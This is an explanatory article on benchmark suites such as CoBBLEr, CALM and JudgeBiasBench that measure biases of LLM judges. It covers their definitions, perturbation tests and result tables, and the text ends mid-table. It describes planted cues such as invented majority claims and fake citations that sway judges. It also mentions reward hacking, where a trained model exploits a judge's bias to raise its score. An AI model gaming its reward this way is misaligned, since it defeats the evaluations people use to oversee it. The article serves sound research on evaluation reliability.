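# Benchmark suites that measure the biases of LLM judges

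## LLM judges and what counts as a bias

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that assesses the output of other models, either by scoring an answer or by choosing the better of two answers to the same question. Developers adopted LLM judges because the older methods work poorly for open-ended questions. Human raters are slow and expensive, and automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how closely a text resembles a reference text, which helps little when a question has many good answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its usual name in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human voters in more than 80% of cases, about as often as the humans agreed with one another, but also that a verdict could depend on factors unrelated to quality, such as which answer came first. Researchers call a systematic effect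 of this kind a judge bias, and since 2023 they have built benchmark suites such as CoBBLEr and CALM to measure these biases.

### Comparing and scoring

In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks one, or declares a tie if the prompt allows it. In scoring, the judge reads a single answer and gives it a number. Both use instructions written in ordinary text. CALM's comparison prompt, reproduced in *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang et al., 2024), lists six qualities to weigh, including helpfulness, accuracy and depth. It instructs the model to ignore the answers' order, their length and the assistants' names, and to give a short explanation followed by the letter A or B.

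Ranking 20 models by comparing every pair takes 190 verdicts per question, while scoring takes 20, and the gap widens as the number of models grows. But Zheng and colleagues expected scores to miss small differences between answers and to drift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a study of how developers test LLM applications, also describes judges as better suited to relative comparison than to absolute scoring.

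Scoring and pairwise comparison can disagree. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) notes that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, yet choose the second when it sees them side by side. Pairwise verdicts can also be inconsistent, since a judge that prefers A to B and B to C may not prefer A to C. Ye and colleagues used comparison for ten of CALM's twelve biases, reasoning that context easily sways a score when the judge has no reference answer. Most of the suites' findings therefore concern judges that compare answers.

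### Where developers use judges

Leaderboards are the most visible use of LLM judges. AlpacaEval, for instance, ranks chat models by having a model such as GPT-4 compare their answers. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which introduced CoBBLEr, remarks that such leaderboards tend to reward long answers and answers that resemble the judge's own. Random variation in a judge's scores can be enough to reorder closely ranked models. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o Mini scored 200 instances per task ten times. The resulting uncertainty was small compared with the gap between strong and weak models but about as large as the gap between neighbours in the ranking, and the paper advises readers to look at broad tiers. A bias that favours one model's style would move the same neighbours in a fixed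 direction, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that judge biases can distort model rankings.

Companies also use judges to test products. A team that changes a prompt or swaps in a new model runs a set of test cases and has a judge grade the results. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, such tests are meant to reveal problems before they reach users. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends a judge from a different model family than the system under test, because LLMs tend to prefer text from themselves and related models.

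The third use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, receives a reward and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. The reward may come from an LLM judge or from a reward model, which is trained to give an answer a single score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, so training can raise the score by exploiting the bias without improving quality. The trained model may become more biased than its judge, since, according to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a preference that is a matter of degree in the judge can become a rule in the model that learns from it.

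### One pair of answers, judged twice

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) applies CALM's method to 15 judges and prints one test item in full. A user asks an AI assistant how far it is from Paris. Assistant A replies that an artificial intelligence has no physical location, so it cannot answer. Assistant B replies, "I am not sure how far I am from Paris." The item's source dataset labels A's reply as better, which makes sense because B's reply implies that the assistant has a location and just doesn't know the distance.

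The test then sends the judge the same question and the same two replies, followed by one added sentence: "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better in this question." The figure is made up. The added sentence is the cue, and adding it is the perturbation. Neither reply has changed, so a judge that chose A without the cue should choose A with it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did choose A with the cue in its prompt, and its explanation dismissed the claimed majority because popularity does not measure accuracy. But over the whole test, which had 1,756 prompts with claimed majorities of 60 to 90%, the cue changed about 6 in every 100 of its verdicts, not counting those that change by chance.

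Ye and colleagues present one example as proof that a claim about majority opinion can bias a judge, but the judge's explanations make it less clear-cut. Given two answers to a question about the taste of freshly baked bread, GPT-4-Turbo first chose Assistant A's. After a sentence claimed that 70% of people preferred Assistant B's, it chose B and appealed to "general consensus". In its first explanation, however, GPT-4-Turbo credited Assistant A with mentioning butter and the smell in the kitchen, which are both in B's answer. It seems to have preferred the same text both times and attached the wrong letter to it once. Because such an error can change a verdict, a single change is weak evidence of bias, and the suites count changes over hundreds of items.

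### Inaccurate, inconsistent, biased

A judge can go wrong on the Paris question in three ways. It is inaccurate if it picks B's reply both with and without the added sentence. It is inconsistent if it picks A, then picks B when given the identical prompt again. It is biased if, over many items of this type, it tends to pick A without the sentence and B with it.

A judge is inaccurate when it fails to recognise quality. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten maths questions with answers from two weaker models, in both orders, and in 14 of 20 cases it accepted a wrong answer as correct. With a reference solution in the prompt, it did so in 3 of 20. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers in the prompt misled it. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish this fault from bias. Let Q stand for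 the qualities of the answers that matter for the task, Z for features that do not matter, such as tone or length, and C for the surrounding context. An ideal verdict is a function f(Q), whereas a real one behaves like f(Q, Z, C). A judge makes an error when it misjudges Q, and has a bias when its verdict shifts systematically with Z or C while Q stays fixed.

Inconsistency is random variation in a judge's verdicts. Most judges run at a temperature setting that adds randomness to their choice of words, which can change the verdict from one run to the next. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that judges agreed with their own earlier verdicts 86% of the time at temperature 1.0. Repeating the question and taking the majority verdict averages out this noise, but it doesn't correct a judge that favours the first answer on every run.

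A judge can give consistent verdicts and still be biased. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had the highest repeat reliability of all the judges studied (0.992), but it was also among those most swayed by the order of the answers. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of judges for software engineering, found that one judge was unstable on plain prompts but became much more repeatable when an emotional tone was introduced into the comparison, presumably because the tone was then deciding the verdict.

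Lukassen and colleagues measured all three faults on the same 439 questions. Each question comes with two answers, one of which is marked as better in a human-preference dataset. Results for four of their judges show that the faults are only loosely related. One of the four, Kev 4B, is a typed decision model, which returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The other three are ordinary LLMs. The last column gives the verdicts that changed when the two answers were swapped, minus those that changed when the same prompt was sent twice.

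| Judge | Verdicts that match the label (%) | Verdicts repeated on an identical prompt (%) | Verdicts changed by swapping the answers, beyond chance (per 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56 | 95.9 | 37 |
| Kev 4B | 65 | 100.0 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 91.1 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80 | 96.4 | 3 |

Kev 4B always gave the same verdict when a prompt was repeated, but the order of the answers still decided about a fifth of its verdicts. Qwen3.8-27B was the least repeatable of the four judges but one of the less biased. Accuracy can also hide a bias. CALM's released data always shows the better answer first, so a judge that favors first answers would look accurate on it. Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the order for that reason.

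### Changes that should leave the verdict alone

The suites rest largely on the idea that some changes to the input should not change the verdict. Software testers call a check for this an invariance test, and Ribeiro and colleagues brought it to language models in 2020. Ye and colleagues write the judge's prompt as P = (I, Q, R₁, R₂), where I is the instruction, Q is the user's question, and R₁ and R₂ are the two answers. A perturbation g alters one part, for example by adding an invented citation to the second answer, which gives (I, Q, R₁, g(R₂)). Ye and colleagues count a difference between the verdicts on the two prompts as a sign of bias.

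This method compares a judge's verdicts before and after a perturbation, so nobody has to know which answer is better. It therefore avoids human ratings, which cost money and reflect the raters' own tastes. Labels are also sometimes wrong, and a wrong label lowers a judge's measured accuracy but doesn't affect the before-and-after comparison. However, a judge that always prefers the worse answer passes the test perfectly. Zhou and colleagues criticize CALM for this, and their own suite counts only the items that the judge got right before the perturbation.

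What should stay the same depends on the test. When the two answers swap places, the letter in the verdict should change, because the same text should win. In CALM's test for overlooked fallacies, the verdict should change because the perturbation breaks the reasoning of the better answer. Zhou and colleagues class a failure there as an error of ability, not a bias. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call a judge "cue-invariant" only if both its verdict and its explanation stay stable when labels and badges change but the texts do not. Otherwise, a judge could keep its verdict but change its reasons to suit the label.

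This assumes that the cue is irrelevant. That is plausible for a made-up poll, but less so for an angry rewrite of a maths solution, because the rewrite may also be harder to follow.

### From three effects to catalogues

Zheng and colleagues described three biases and built a separate small experiment for each. To test position bias, the tendency to favor an answer for its place in the prompt, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave pairs of nearly equal quality. They then showed every pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent results in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. In 75.0% of cases, Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the test is harsh, because even humans could not always tell the two answers apart.

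Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers that are no better than shorter ones. "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tests for it using 23 answers that contain a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding information, and the rephrased copy was inserted above the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded version as better in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

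They could not determine whether judges have the third bias, self-enhancement, which is a preference for their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But both also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. A controlled test would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which they saw no easy way to do.

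CoBBLEr followed in September 2023 and was the first of the catalogues. Koo and colleagues had 16 models compare one another's answers to 50 questions and looked for six biases. Some, such as a preference for the first answer, can appear in a plain comparison, while others need an added sentence, such as a claim that 85% of people prefer one system. They reported signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons. In October 2024, CALM raised the number of biases to twelve, adding invented citations, emotional tone and identity notes, among others. It used an LLM to write many of the altered answers.

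The suites of 2026 extend this work in several ways. *BiasScope* (2026) searches for biases automatically instead of relying on a predefined list. JudgeBiasBench, by Zhou and colleagues, also covers twelve biases, and it tests both judges that write out a verdict and reward models, which return only a score for use in training. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tests judges that handle images as well as text and finds position, verbosity and self-enhancement bias there too, with verbosity bias stronger than position bias. In October 2026 Lukassen and colleagues ran nine of CALM's twelve tests on eight typed decision models, which had been on the market for a few weeks at most, and found between three and eight biases in each.

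## Which biases the suites define

CoBBLEr, CALM and JudgeBiasBench list 30 biases between them, but several names refer to the same bias. Merging the duplicates leaves 17 types, and only three appear in every suite: reactions to the order of the answers, their length and a claimed majority. All six of CoBBLEr's types reappear in CALM, four of them under new names. JudgeBiasBench leaves out six of CALM's types and adds five of its own.

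### The three lists side by side

The table groups the bias types by what differs between the two situations a test compares. Ye and colleagues instead sort CALM's types by whether a test changes the answers, affects their meaning or works through the instruction. That scheme is hard to use for classification because self-enhancement fits none of the three categories and refinement awareness fits all of them.

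Many of the examples use a toy question about which of two decimals is larger. The number 3.8 is larger than 3.11, and 0.9 is larger than 0.11, but a careless reader may think the opposite because 11 is larger than 8 or 9. A dash means the suite doesn't include that type of bias.

| What differs | CoBBLEr | CALM | JudgeBiasBench | The judge's tendency | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Order | Position | Position | Prefers an answer for its place in the prompt | Picks the first answer, and picks the first again after the two swap places |
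| Names | Compassion fade | Compassion fade | – | Judges differently when it sees the names of known models | "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" become "Llama-7B" and "GPT-4" |
| Wording | Salience | Verbosity | Length | Prefers longer answers (CoBBLEr also counts a preference for shorter ones) | "As we all know, in mathematics, 3.11 is greater than 3.8" beats "3.8 > 3.11" |
| Wording | – | Authority | Authority | Trusts an answer more because it cites a source | A wrong answer gains an invented book reference with a page number |
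| Wording | – | Sentiment | Sentiment | Reacts to emotional tone | An answer opens with "Regrettably" and laments the cruelty of reality |
| Wording | – | Fallacy oversight | – | Accepts a right conclusion despite broken reasoning | "3.8 has fewer digits, so 3.8 > 3.11" |
| Wording | – | – | Beauty | Prefers attractive formatting | A wrong answer has a heading and bold type |
| Wording | – | – | Assertiveness | Prefers confident answers to hedged ones | "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9" |
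| Wording | – | – | Sycophancy | Prefers answers that agree with or flatter the user | The user believes that 0.11 is larger, and the answer agrees |
| Wording | – | – | Concreteness | Prefers specific figures and technical terms | An answer adds that 0.110 is "0.20 greater" than 0.90 |
| Side information | Bandwagon | Bandwagon | Bandwagon | Follows a claimed majority | A sentence claims that 90% of people prefer the second answer |
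| Side information | Attentional | Distraction | – | Reacts to irrelevant facts about an assistant | "System Star likes to eat oranges and apples" |
| Side information | – | Diversity | Gender, race | Reacts to the supposed author's identity | A note describes one assistant as a refugee |
| Side information | – | – | Superficial reflection | Takes the later answer for a considered correction of the earlier one | "Wait, wait, wait" stands between the two answers |
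| The judge's relation to the answer | Egocentric | Self-enhancement | – | Favours its own answers | The judge scores its own answer higher than other judges score it |
| The judge's relation to the answer | – | Refinement awareness | – | Scores an answer differently when it knows that the answer is a revision | A revised answer scores 7 alone and 8 together with its history |
| The judge's instructions | – | Chain of thought | – | Reaches other verdicts when told to reason first | The prompt tells the judge to solve the question itself before comparing |

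### How CoBBLEr's six were chosen

Of the three groups, only Koo and colleagues set out criteria for choosing biases. Their first criterion, general applicability, rules out biases that depend on subtleties of one particular prompt. Impartiality requires that the prompt contain no leading statements. Memorylessness requires that each verdict not rely on the judge's earlier behaviour.

Koo and colleagues split the six types into two groups. Implicit biases (order, compassion fade, egocentric and salience) can appear when a judge compares two answers without any added statement. Induced biases (bandwagon and attentional) require an added statement that is false or off-topic, and Koo and colleagues liken them to adversarial attacks. They admit that induced biases do not entirely meet the impartiality criterion, but maintain that they can still be observed in evaluation settings. This is more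 convincing for bandwagon bias than for attentional bias, because a prompt might include other people's votes but seems unlikely to include an irrelevant detail such as which fruit a system likes.

The split is also not entirely clean. Compassion fade counts as implicit, but its test prompt adds information by replacing neutral aliases with real model names and labeling the judge's own answer "(You)".

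Most of the types that CALM and JudgeBiasBench added would fail the impartiality criterion, because the tester plants a cue on purpose. Refinement awareness also partly conflicts with the memorylessness criterion, since the judge reads the conversation in which the answer was developed. Giving up impartiality is reasonable, though, because a planted cue makes it much clearer what the judge reacted to. When a judge picks the longer of two answers in a plain comparison, that answer may simply be better, a difficulty that Koo and colleagues acknowledge.

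Ye and colleagues use "implicit" in another sense. They call a bias explicit when the judge's explanation credits the cue, and implicit when the cue influences the verdict but the explanation doesn't mention it. In their example of an explicit bias, GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to an answer about global poverty after an invented web address was added to it, and praised the answer's World Bank statistics. This example does not clearly show a judge crediting the cue, because those statistics were in the answer from the start and GPT-3.5 Turbo had mentioned them in its first explanation too.

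### Order and names

Order bias and position bias are two names for the same bias. Koo and colleagues count it when a judge picks the first answer in both orders of a pair, or the last answer in both. Ye and colleagues extend the test to three and four answers. This is the purest type of bias because swapping two answers changes only their order.

Compassion fade is the most misleading name on the list. In psychology, it means that people feel less compassion and give less as the number of people in need grows. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) asked Swedish students how much they would donate to one or two hungry children, shown with photographs and names. The average was 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 kronor for two together. When other students could donate money they had just earned, the averages were 24.5 and 21.5 kronor.

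Koo and colleagues cite this research and state that they modified the definition. In their version, a judge shows compassion fade if its verdicts differ between recognisable model names and aliases such as "System Star". This keeps only the original idea that someone is identifiable. It involves no people in need and no increase in their number, and it does not predict which way the verdicts will move. CALM kept the name, as did *BiasScope*, which starts its search for new biases from a library that includes several of CALM's. "Model-name bias" would be a better term.

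The new definition also does not specify whether the judge reacts to a model's reputation or to any name. Koo and colleagues concede that the effect in their data may resemble the effect of inserting random names. Ye and colleagues' example targets reputation more directly, because it labels the wrong answer GPT-4 and the right one Llama-7B, so a judge that trusts reputations would choose the wrong answer.

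### The wording of an answer

Salience, verbosity and length bias all concern how long an answer is, but the definitions differ. In CoBBLEr, an unbiased judge prefers the longer answer half the time, so a preference for shorter answers is also a bias. CALM and JudgeBiasBench count only a preference for longer answers as bias. This is too narrow even for CALM's own results, since Ye and colleagues found that some judges dislike excessively wordy answers. A definition that fixes the direction in advance can miss bias in the other direction. Lukassen and colleagues point out that padding may make an answer look thorough or long-winded, and that a fake citation may lend authority or raise doubt.

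CALM defines authority bias in terms of statements by authority figures, but only one of its three cues is a quotation from a famous person. The other two are a book reference and a web address, so the test mostly measures whether an answer does better when it appears to cite a source.

CALM defines sentiment bias as a preference for positive or negative emotional expression. Ye and colleagues found that judges mostly resist emotional language, but not always. In one example, the question is whether "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page that runs from "lever" to "litter". Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred a sober answer to a chatty one, but switched after GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the sober answer in an angry tone. It still called the angry answer more direct and precise, but added that the tone might put off some users. Whether this is a bias is debatable, since an answer that scolds the user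 is arguably less helpful.

Fallacy oversight differs from the others in this group because the judge is at fault if it does not react to the rewrite, which makes the reasoning of the better answer wrong but keeps its conclusion. Zhou and colleagues leave it out of JudgeBiasBench because they consider this failure an error rather than a bias.

CALM has some reason to call fallacy oversight a bias, since its definition describes a judge that looks only at whether the final result is correct, and that habit would cause systematic errors. But the test cannot distinguish the habit from a plain inability to find the flaw. In the dictionary example, both answers correctly say that "laughter" is not on the page, but both wrongly explain that it comes after "litter", when it comes before "lever". Claude 3.5 Sonnet praised the sober answer's account of how dictionaries work as accurate. It did so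 before any perturbation, so this looks like an ordinary mistake. Zhou and colleagues illustrate fallacy oversight with an answer claiming that the square root of 36 is 7, which does not quite fit either, because the conclusion is as wrong as the reasoning.

The four wording types that only JudgeBiasBench has are beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy and concreteness. Zhou and colleagues group them with length, authority and sentiment as "superficial quality", meaning surface features that make a text seem competent without making it so. Sycophancy usually means that a model tells users what they want to hear, but as a judge bias it means that the judge rewards another model for doing so.

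Concreteness is the hardest of the four to defend as a bias. Detail is often a merit, and CALM's judging prompt lists depth and level of detail among the qualities to weigh. Preferring a concrete answer is a fault only if the details are empty or false, like the "0.20" in the table. Testing for this bias therefore depends heavily on a rewrite that makes an answer look more detailed without adding real information.

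### Side information in the prompt

All three suites include bandwagon bias under that name and test it with nearly the same cue, which is a sentence containing an invented percentage. CoBBLEr's attentional bias is also similar to CALM's distraction bias. Both suites add an irrelevant fact about one of the systems, such as a 60-second handstand or two trips around Europe in CoBBLEr, and a love of pasta in CALM. But Koo and colleagues also count a judge as distracted if it gives far fewer valid responses when the irrelevant sentence is present. A judge that stops following the required format has failed, but its verdicts may not have moved towards the system mentioned.

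CALM classes judges' reactions to identity as diversity bias, and JudgeBiasBench classes them as gender bias or race bias. For CALM, Ye and colleagues chose six identities (female, Black, homosexual, Muslim, refugee and HIV-positive) and put a note about one assistant's "true identity" in the instruction. For JudgeBiasBench, Zhou and colleagues put a phrase such as "I am a woman" at the start of the better answer. Their overview of earlier work wrongly lists CALM as having no diversity tests.

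CALM's version is odd because its prompt introduces both respondents as AI assistants, and a note then says that one of them is a refugee. A changed verdict might therefore reflect confusion as much as prejudice. Lukassen and colleagues added a control for this, a note that calls the assistant a software engineer. If this note changes as many verdicts as the others do, the changes come from the presence of a note and not from the group it names.

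The position of the identity cue also determines which judges a suite can test. A reward model typically scores each answer separately, so a note about "Assistant A" does not work. Lukassen and colleagues count five CALM tests that do not apply to reward models because they either change the order of the answers or refer to them by label. An identity phrase inside the answer works for both kinds of judge, so Zhou and colleagues could test reward models for gender and race bias.

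Superficial reflection is a newer type of bias. The test puts the better answer first and inserts a short phrase between the two answers, as if someone had stopped to reconsider. The second answer then looks like the result of further thought, although neither answer has changed. Zhou and colleagues class superficial reflection with bandwagon bias as a context bias, because in both cases the cue lies outside the answers.

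### The judge's own answers and instructions

Egocentric bias and self-enhancement bias both describe a judge favouring its own answers, but they are measured against different baselines. According to Koo and colleagues, an unbiased judge would choose its own answers and those of other models equally often, though they note that some models write better answers and so have good reason to choose themselves. Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the score a judge gives its own answer with the scores other judges give the same answer. This comparison also has a weakness, because a judge that gives every answer a high score will seem to favour itself.

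CoBBLEr's version with aliases doesn't label which answer is the judge's own, and CALM also hides authorship. A judge that prefers its own answers under these conditions may only be favoring text similar to what it would generate, although the word "egocentric" suggests that it recognizes the answers as its own.

CALM and BiasScope define refinement awareness differently. In CALM, a model answers a question, revises its answer on request, and then scores the revised answer twice, once alone and once with the conversation. In BiasScope, the cue is only a label, such as a remark that experts have polished the text. The conversation in CALM also includes the weaker first draft, so the revised answer may score higher because it looks better by contrast rather than because of the cue that it was revised.

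Chain of thought, in which a model reasons step by step before it answers, is not a bias in the ordinary sense, because CALM's test compares two ways of judging and involves no irrelevant cue. A better way of judging should change some verdicts, so Ye and colleagues measure the change in accuracy, which rose for all six of their judges, by between 1% and 7%. The comparison does not isolate the reasoning step. CALM's standard prompt already asks for a short explanation before the verdict. The chain-of-thought prompt tells the judge to solve the question on its own first, but it also replaces the six qualities to weigh with just correctness and helpfulness.

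Lukassen and colleagues left out the chain-of-thought, self-enhancement and refinement-awareness biases when they tested typed decision models. All three concern the judge's own reasoning or answers, which these models do not write.

### Are these biases "cognitive"?

Koo and colleagues use the term "cognitive biases" and took several of their bias names from psychology. The term could mean only that the verdicts of LLM judges shift in ways that resemble human errors, or it could also mean that a similar process causes both. Koo and colleagues mostly stay with the first meaning, writing of human-like biases that models amplify and noting that most models learn from human data. Ye and colleagues lean further towards the second. They suggest that judge biases may originate in the limits of human cognition, and they connect sentiment bias with the affect heuristic, the human habit of letting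 feelings guide a judgment.

Models could plausibly acquire such biases from their training text. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, point out that models learn from large amounts of text written by people, who are prone to bias. But this supports only the weak claim, because a model can learn from text that people tend to side with the majority without having whatever makes people do so. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, makes the general point that similar language does not imply a similar cognitive architecture. He is arguing against the belief that humans think like language models, but the argument applies equally to the belief that language models think like humans.

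The original research on compassion fade provides evidence for a mechanism. Västfjäll and colleagues asked participants how they felt about donating and, in a further experiment, recorded the activity of a facial muscle involved in smiling. In the first experiment, the difference in feeling statistically accounted for the difference in donations, while the belief that a gift would make a real difference did not. The judge suites provide no comparable evidence. They record verdicts and sometimes explanations, but an explanation may leave out what decided the verdict.

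The resemblance between CoBBLEr's "cognitive" biases and human ones is only partly established. Koo and colleagues gave human raters four of their six tests and found the same kinds of bias, though weaker than in the average model. They left out compassion fade, because people are unlikely to care about the names of models, and egocentric bias, because the raters had not written any of the answers.

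*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested the comparison with humans more strictly, using survey questions. It covered five well-known human response biases and three changes, such as typos, that are known not to affect people. All the models behaved unlike humans in some way, for instance by shifting in the opposite direction or reacting to the harmless changes. The models are now old, but the design is still good. A bias is human-like only if changes that don't affect people also don't affect the judge, and CoBBLEr does not test for that.

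Supporting the strong claim would require looking inside the models. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) recommends combining behavioural experiments with studies of mechanisms, since psychology developed its methods for human subjects. It also warns against applying human standards to models without justification. A catalogue drawn from psychology may well overlook faults that people do not have. Superficial reflection, for example, probably has more to do with how models write out their reasoning than with any known human weakness.

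Calling something a cognitive bias also implies that it is irrational, which is a separate question. The philosopher David Thorstad, writing for Vanderbilt University's Robert Penn Warren Center, describes a cautious position that some alleged biases are non-existent, ill-formed or even desirable, while others are real and harmful. Among the biases the suites list, position bias is real and has no obvious defence, and chain of thought is ill-formed as a bias. Compassion fade is less clear, because the name of a strong model is some evidence that its answer is good. It is a fault in CALM because the prompt tells the judge not to favour certain names.

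## CoBBLEr: design, scoring and results

Koo and colleagues extended CoBBLEr in 2024, but nearly all of the judges they tested, such as ChatGPT, the original GPT-4 and Alpaca, came out in 2023 or earlier. The scores are therefore out of date, and Koo and colleagues warned that such results would not stay current for long. The counting rules have lasted longer because later papers reused them, but several are easy to misread.

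### The pipeline

Half of CoBBLEr's 50 questions come from ELI5, a dataset built from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The other half come from a part of the BigBench collection whose questions need several steps of reasoning. One question is whether basil is safe from hypervitaminosis D, the illness caused by too much vitamin D. Every question has a reference answer, and for ELI5 this is the forum users' top-voted answer. Sixteen models answered all the questions, producing 800 answers.

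The same models then served as judges. Fifteen answers to one question form 105 pairs, so 50 questions give 5,250 pairs. Each judge compared every pair twice under each of four prompts, for a total of 42,000 verdicts. The prompts were a plain one, one with real model names, one with a claimed majority and one with an irrelevant fact. Llama 2, a late addition to the study, was the only judge to compare all 16 models' answers.

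The plain prompt contains the question, the reference answer and the two answers to compare, labelled "System Star" and "System Square". The judge must pick the more coherent of the two and reply "System _ is better", with no explanation and no option of a tie. Koo and colleagues sent each prompt once, at temperature 1.0, so the scores mix bias with random variation. The judges also could not reason in writing before choosing, which may have made some biases stronger.

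Koo and colleagues also asked judges to rank four answers at once, but most could not do it. Falcon gave a valid ranking in 38% of cases and the smallest Vicuna in 2%. Alpaca ranked the first answer listed at the top every time, although in pairs it strongly preferred the second.

### How each bias is counted

The table gives the counting rule for each bias, the score that Koo and colleagues obtained by choosing at random, and the score of an ideal judge that always picks the better answer.

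| Bias | What adds to the score | Random choice | Ideal judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The judge picks the first answer in both orders, or the last in both (two separate scores) | 0.24 first, 0.25 last | 0 |
| Compassion fade | The same two counts, with real model names instead of aliases | 0.24 first, 0.25 last | 0 |
| Egocentric | The judge picks its own answer | 0.24 | Depends on how good its answers are |
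| Salience | The judge picks the longer answer | 0.50 | Depends on whether longer answers are better |
| Bandwagon | The judge picks the answer that the claimed majority prefers | 0.25 | 0 |
| Attentional | The judge picks the answer whose system the irrelevant fact mentions, or gives far fewer valid replies | 0.25 | 0 |

If a judge picks the same position in both orders, Koo and colleagues count the pair as order bias and leave it out of the salience and egocentric counts. This probably explains why random choice scores 0.24 and not 0.5 on egocentric bias, since a random judge picks its own answer in both orders only a quarter of the time.

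The bandwagon rule is less clear. The final paper counts a judge as influenced if it chooses the system named in the added sentence. Random choice would score 0.5 under that rule, but the baseline is 0.25. The first version of the paper describes two prompts for each pair, one saying that 85% of people favour System Star and the other that 85% favour System Square. A baseline of 0.25 makes sense if a pair counts only when the judge follows the sentence both times. The study with human raters fits this reading, because it showed each of 15 pairs twice and divided the number of biased pairs by 15.

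### What the random baseline can show

Koo and colleagues call a judge biased if it scores above the random baseline. For order bias, a judge that chooses at random picks the first answer in both orders with probability ½ × ½ = ¼, and the last answer in both with the same probability. In the other half of cases, it picks the same answer twice. A judge that always picks the better answer, regardless of position, scores 0 on both measures.

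The baseline of 0.25 is thus the score of a judge that picks at random, without favouring either position. It does not separate biased judges from unbiased ones. A judge that recognises the better answer in 80% of pairs and always picks the first answer in the remaining 20%, where the two are close, would score 0.20 for first and 0 for last. Both scores are below the baseline, even though position decides every close call. GPT-4 also scored below the baseline, with 0.17 for first and 0.06 for last, yet it stuck to the first position almost three times as often as to the last.

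Subtracting the last score from the first gives a better measure, because random variation adds equally to both scores on average and so cancels out. The difference equals the share of all verdicts that went to the first position minus the share that went to the last, since a pair where the judge picks the same answer twice adds one verdict to each position. For GPT-4 the difference is 0.11, which means that it chose the first answer in about 56% of its verdicts. The sum of the two scores is the share of pairs in which the winning answer changed when the order changed.

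| Judge | First in both orders | Last in both orders | First minus last | First plus last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.06 | +0.11 | 0.23 |
| InstructGPT | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.10 | 0.38 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.32 | 0.17 | +0.15 | 0.49 |
| ChatGPT | 0.38 | 0.03 | +0.35 | 0.41 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.74 | 0.03 | +0.71 | 0.77 |
| Alpaca 13B | 0.00 | 0.82 | −0.82 | 0.82 |
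| GPT-4, real names shown | 0.46 | 0.33 | +0.13 | 0.79 |

GPT-4 and InstructGPT both passed the threshold test, but they favoured opposite positions by about the same amount. Vicuna failed it. Its preference for one position was not much larger than GPT-4's, but its verdicts depended on the order as often as random choices would. ChatGPT's verdicts changed with the order somewhat less often than Vicuna's, but when they did, they nearly always favoured the first position.

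Koo and colleagues also tested whether a judge's score differs significantly from the random one, but this test has the same weakness as the threshold. GPT-4's first-position score differs significantly (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁷) because it is lower than the random score, and a perfect judge would get an even more significant result.

The last row of the table covers compassion fade, the test with real model names. Koo and colleagues took the large gaps between the scores with and without names as evidence that names influence verdicts. They probably do, but the count is badly suited to showing how. A judge that always sided with the most famous name would score 0, because it would choose the same answer in both orders. The count instead measures sensitivity to order once names are visible. With names added, GPT-4's lean towards the first position barely changed (from +0.11 to +0.13), but the share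 of pairs in which its winner changed when the order was swapped rose from 0.23 to 0.79. Random variation cannot push that share above one half, so GPT-4 must have stuck to a position in most pairs, the first in some and the last in others. The scores don't explain why names would have this effect.

### GPT-4's 0.0 and ChatGPT's 0.86

Bandwagon bias produced the highest scores in the suite. Ten of the 16 judges scored above 0.70, and ChatGPT scored 0.86. If a pair counts only when the judge sides with the invented majority both times, then in 86% of pairs ChatGPT switched its choice when the majority switched, regardless of the answers' quality.

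GPT-4 scored 0.0. The natural explanation is that it ignored the sentence, since a judge that picks the same answer both times agrees with the claimed majority only once. A judge would also score 0.0 if it always voted against the majority, or if it ignored the sentence in some pairs and voted against the majority in others. If the count were per prompt, GPT-4's score would mean that it voted against the majority every time, which is hard to believe. Comparing these verdicts with the judge's verdicts on the plain prompt would show whether it ignored the sentence, and CALM later made this kind of comparison.

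In an appendix, Koo and colleagues varied the percentage to test whether the judges were reacting to it. One variant used a random figure between 50% and 85%, and another claimed that 0% of people prefer the named system.

| Judge | "85%" | Random, 50–85% | "0%" | Irrelevant fact (attentional bias) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
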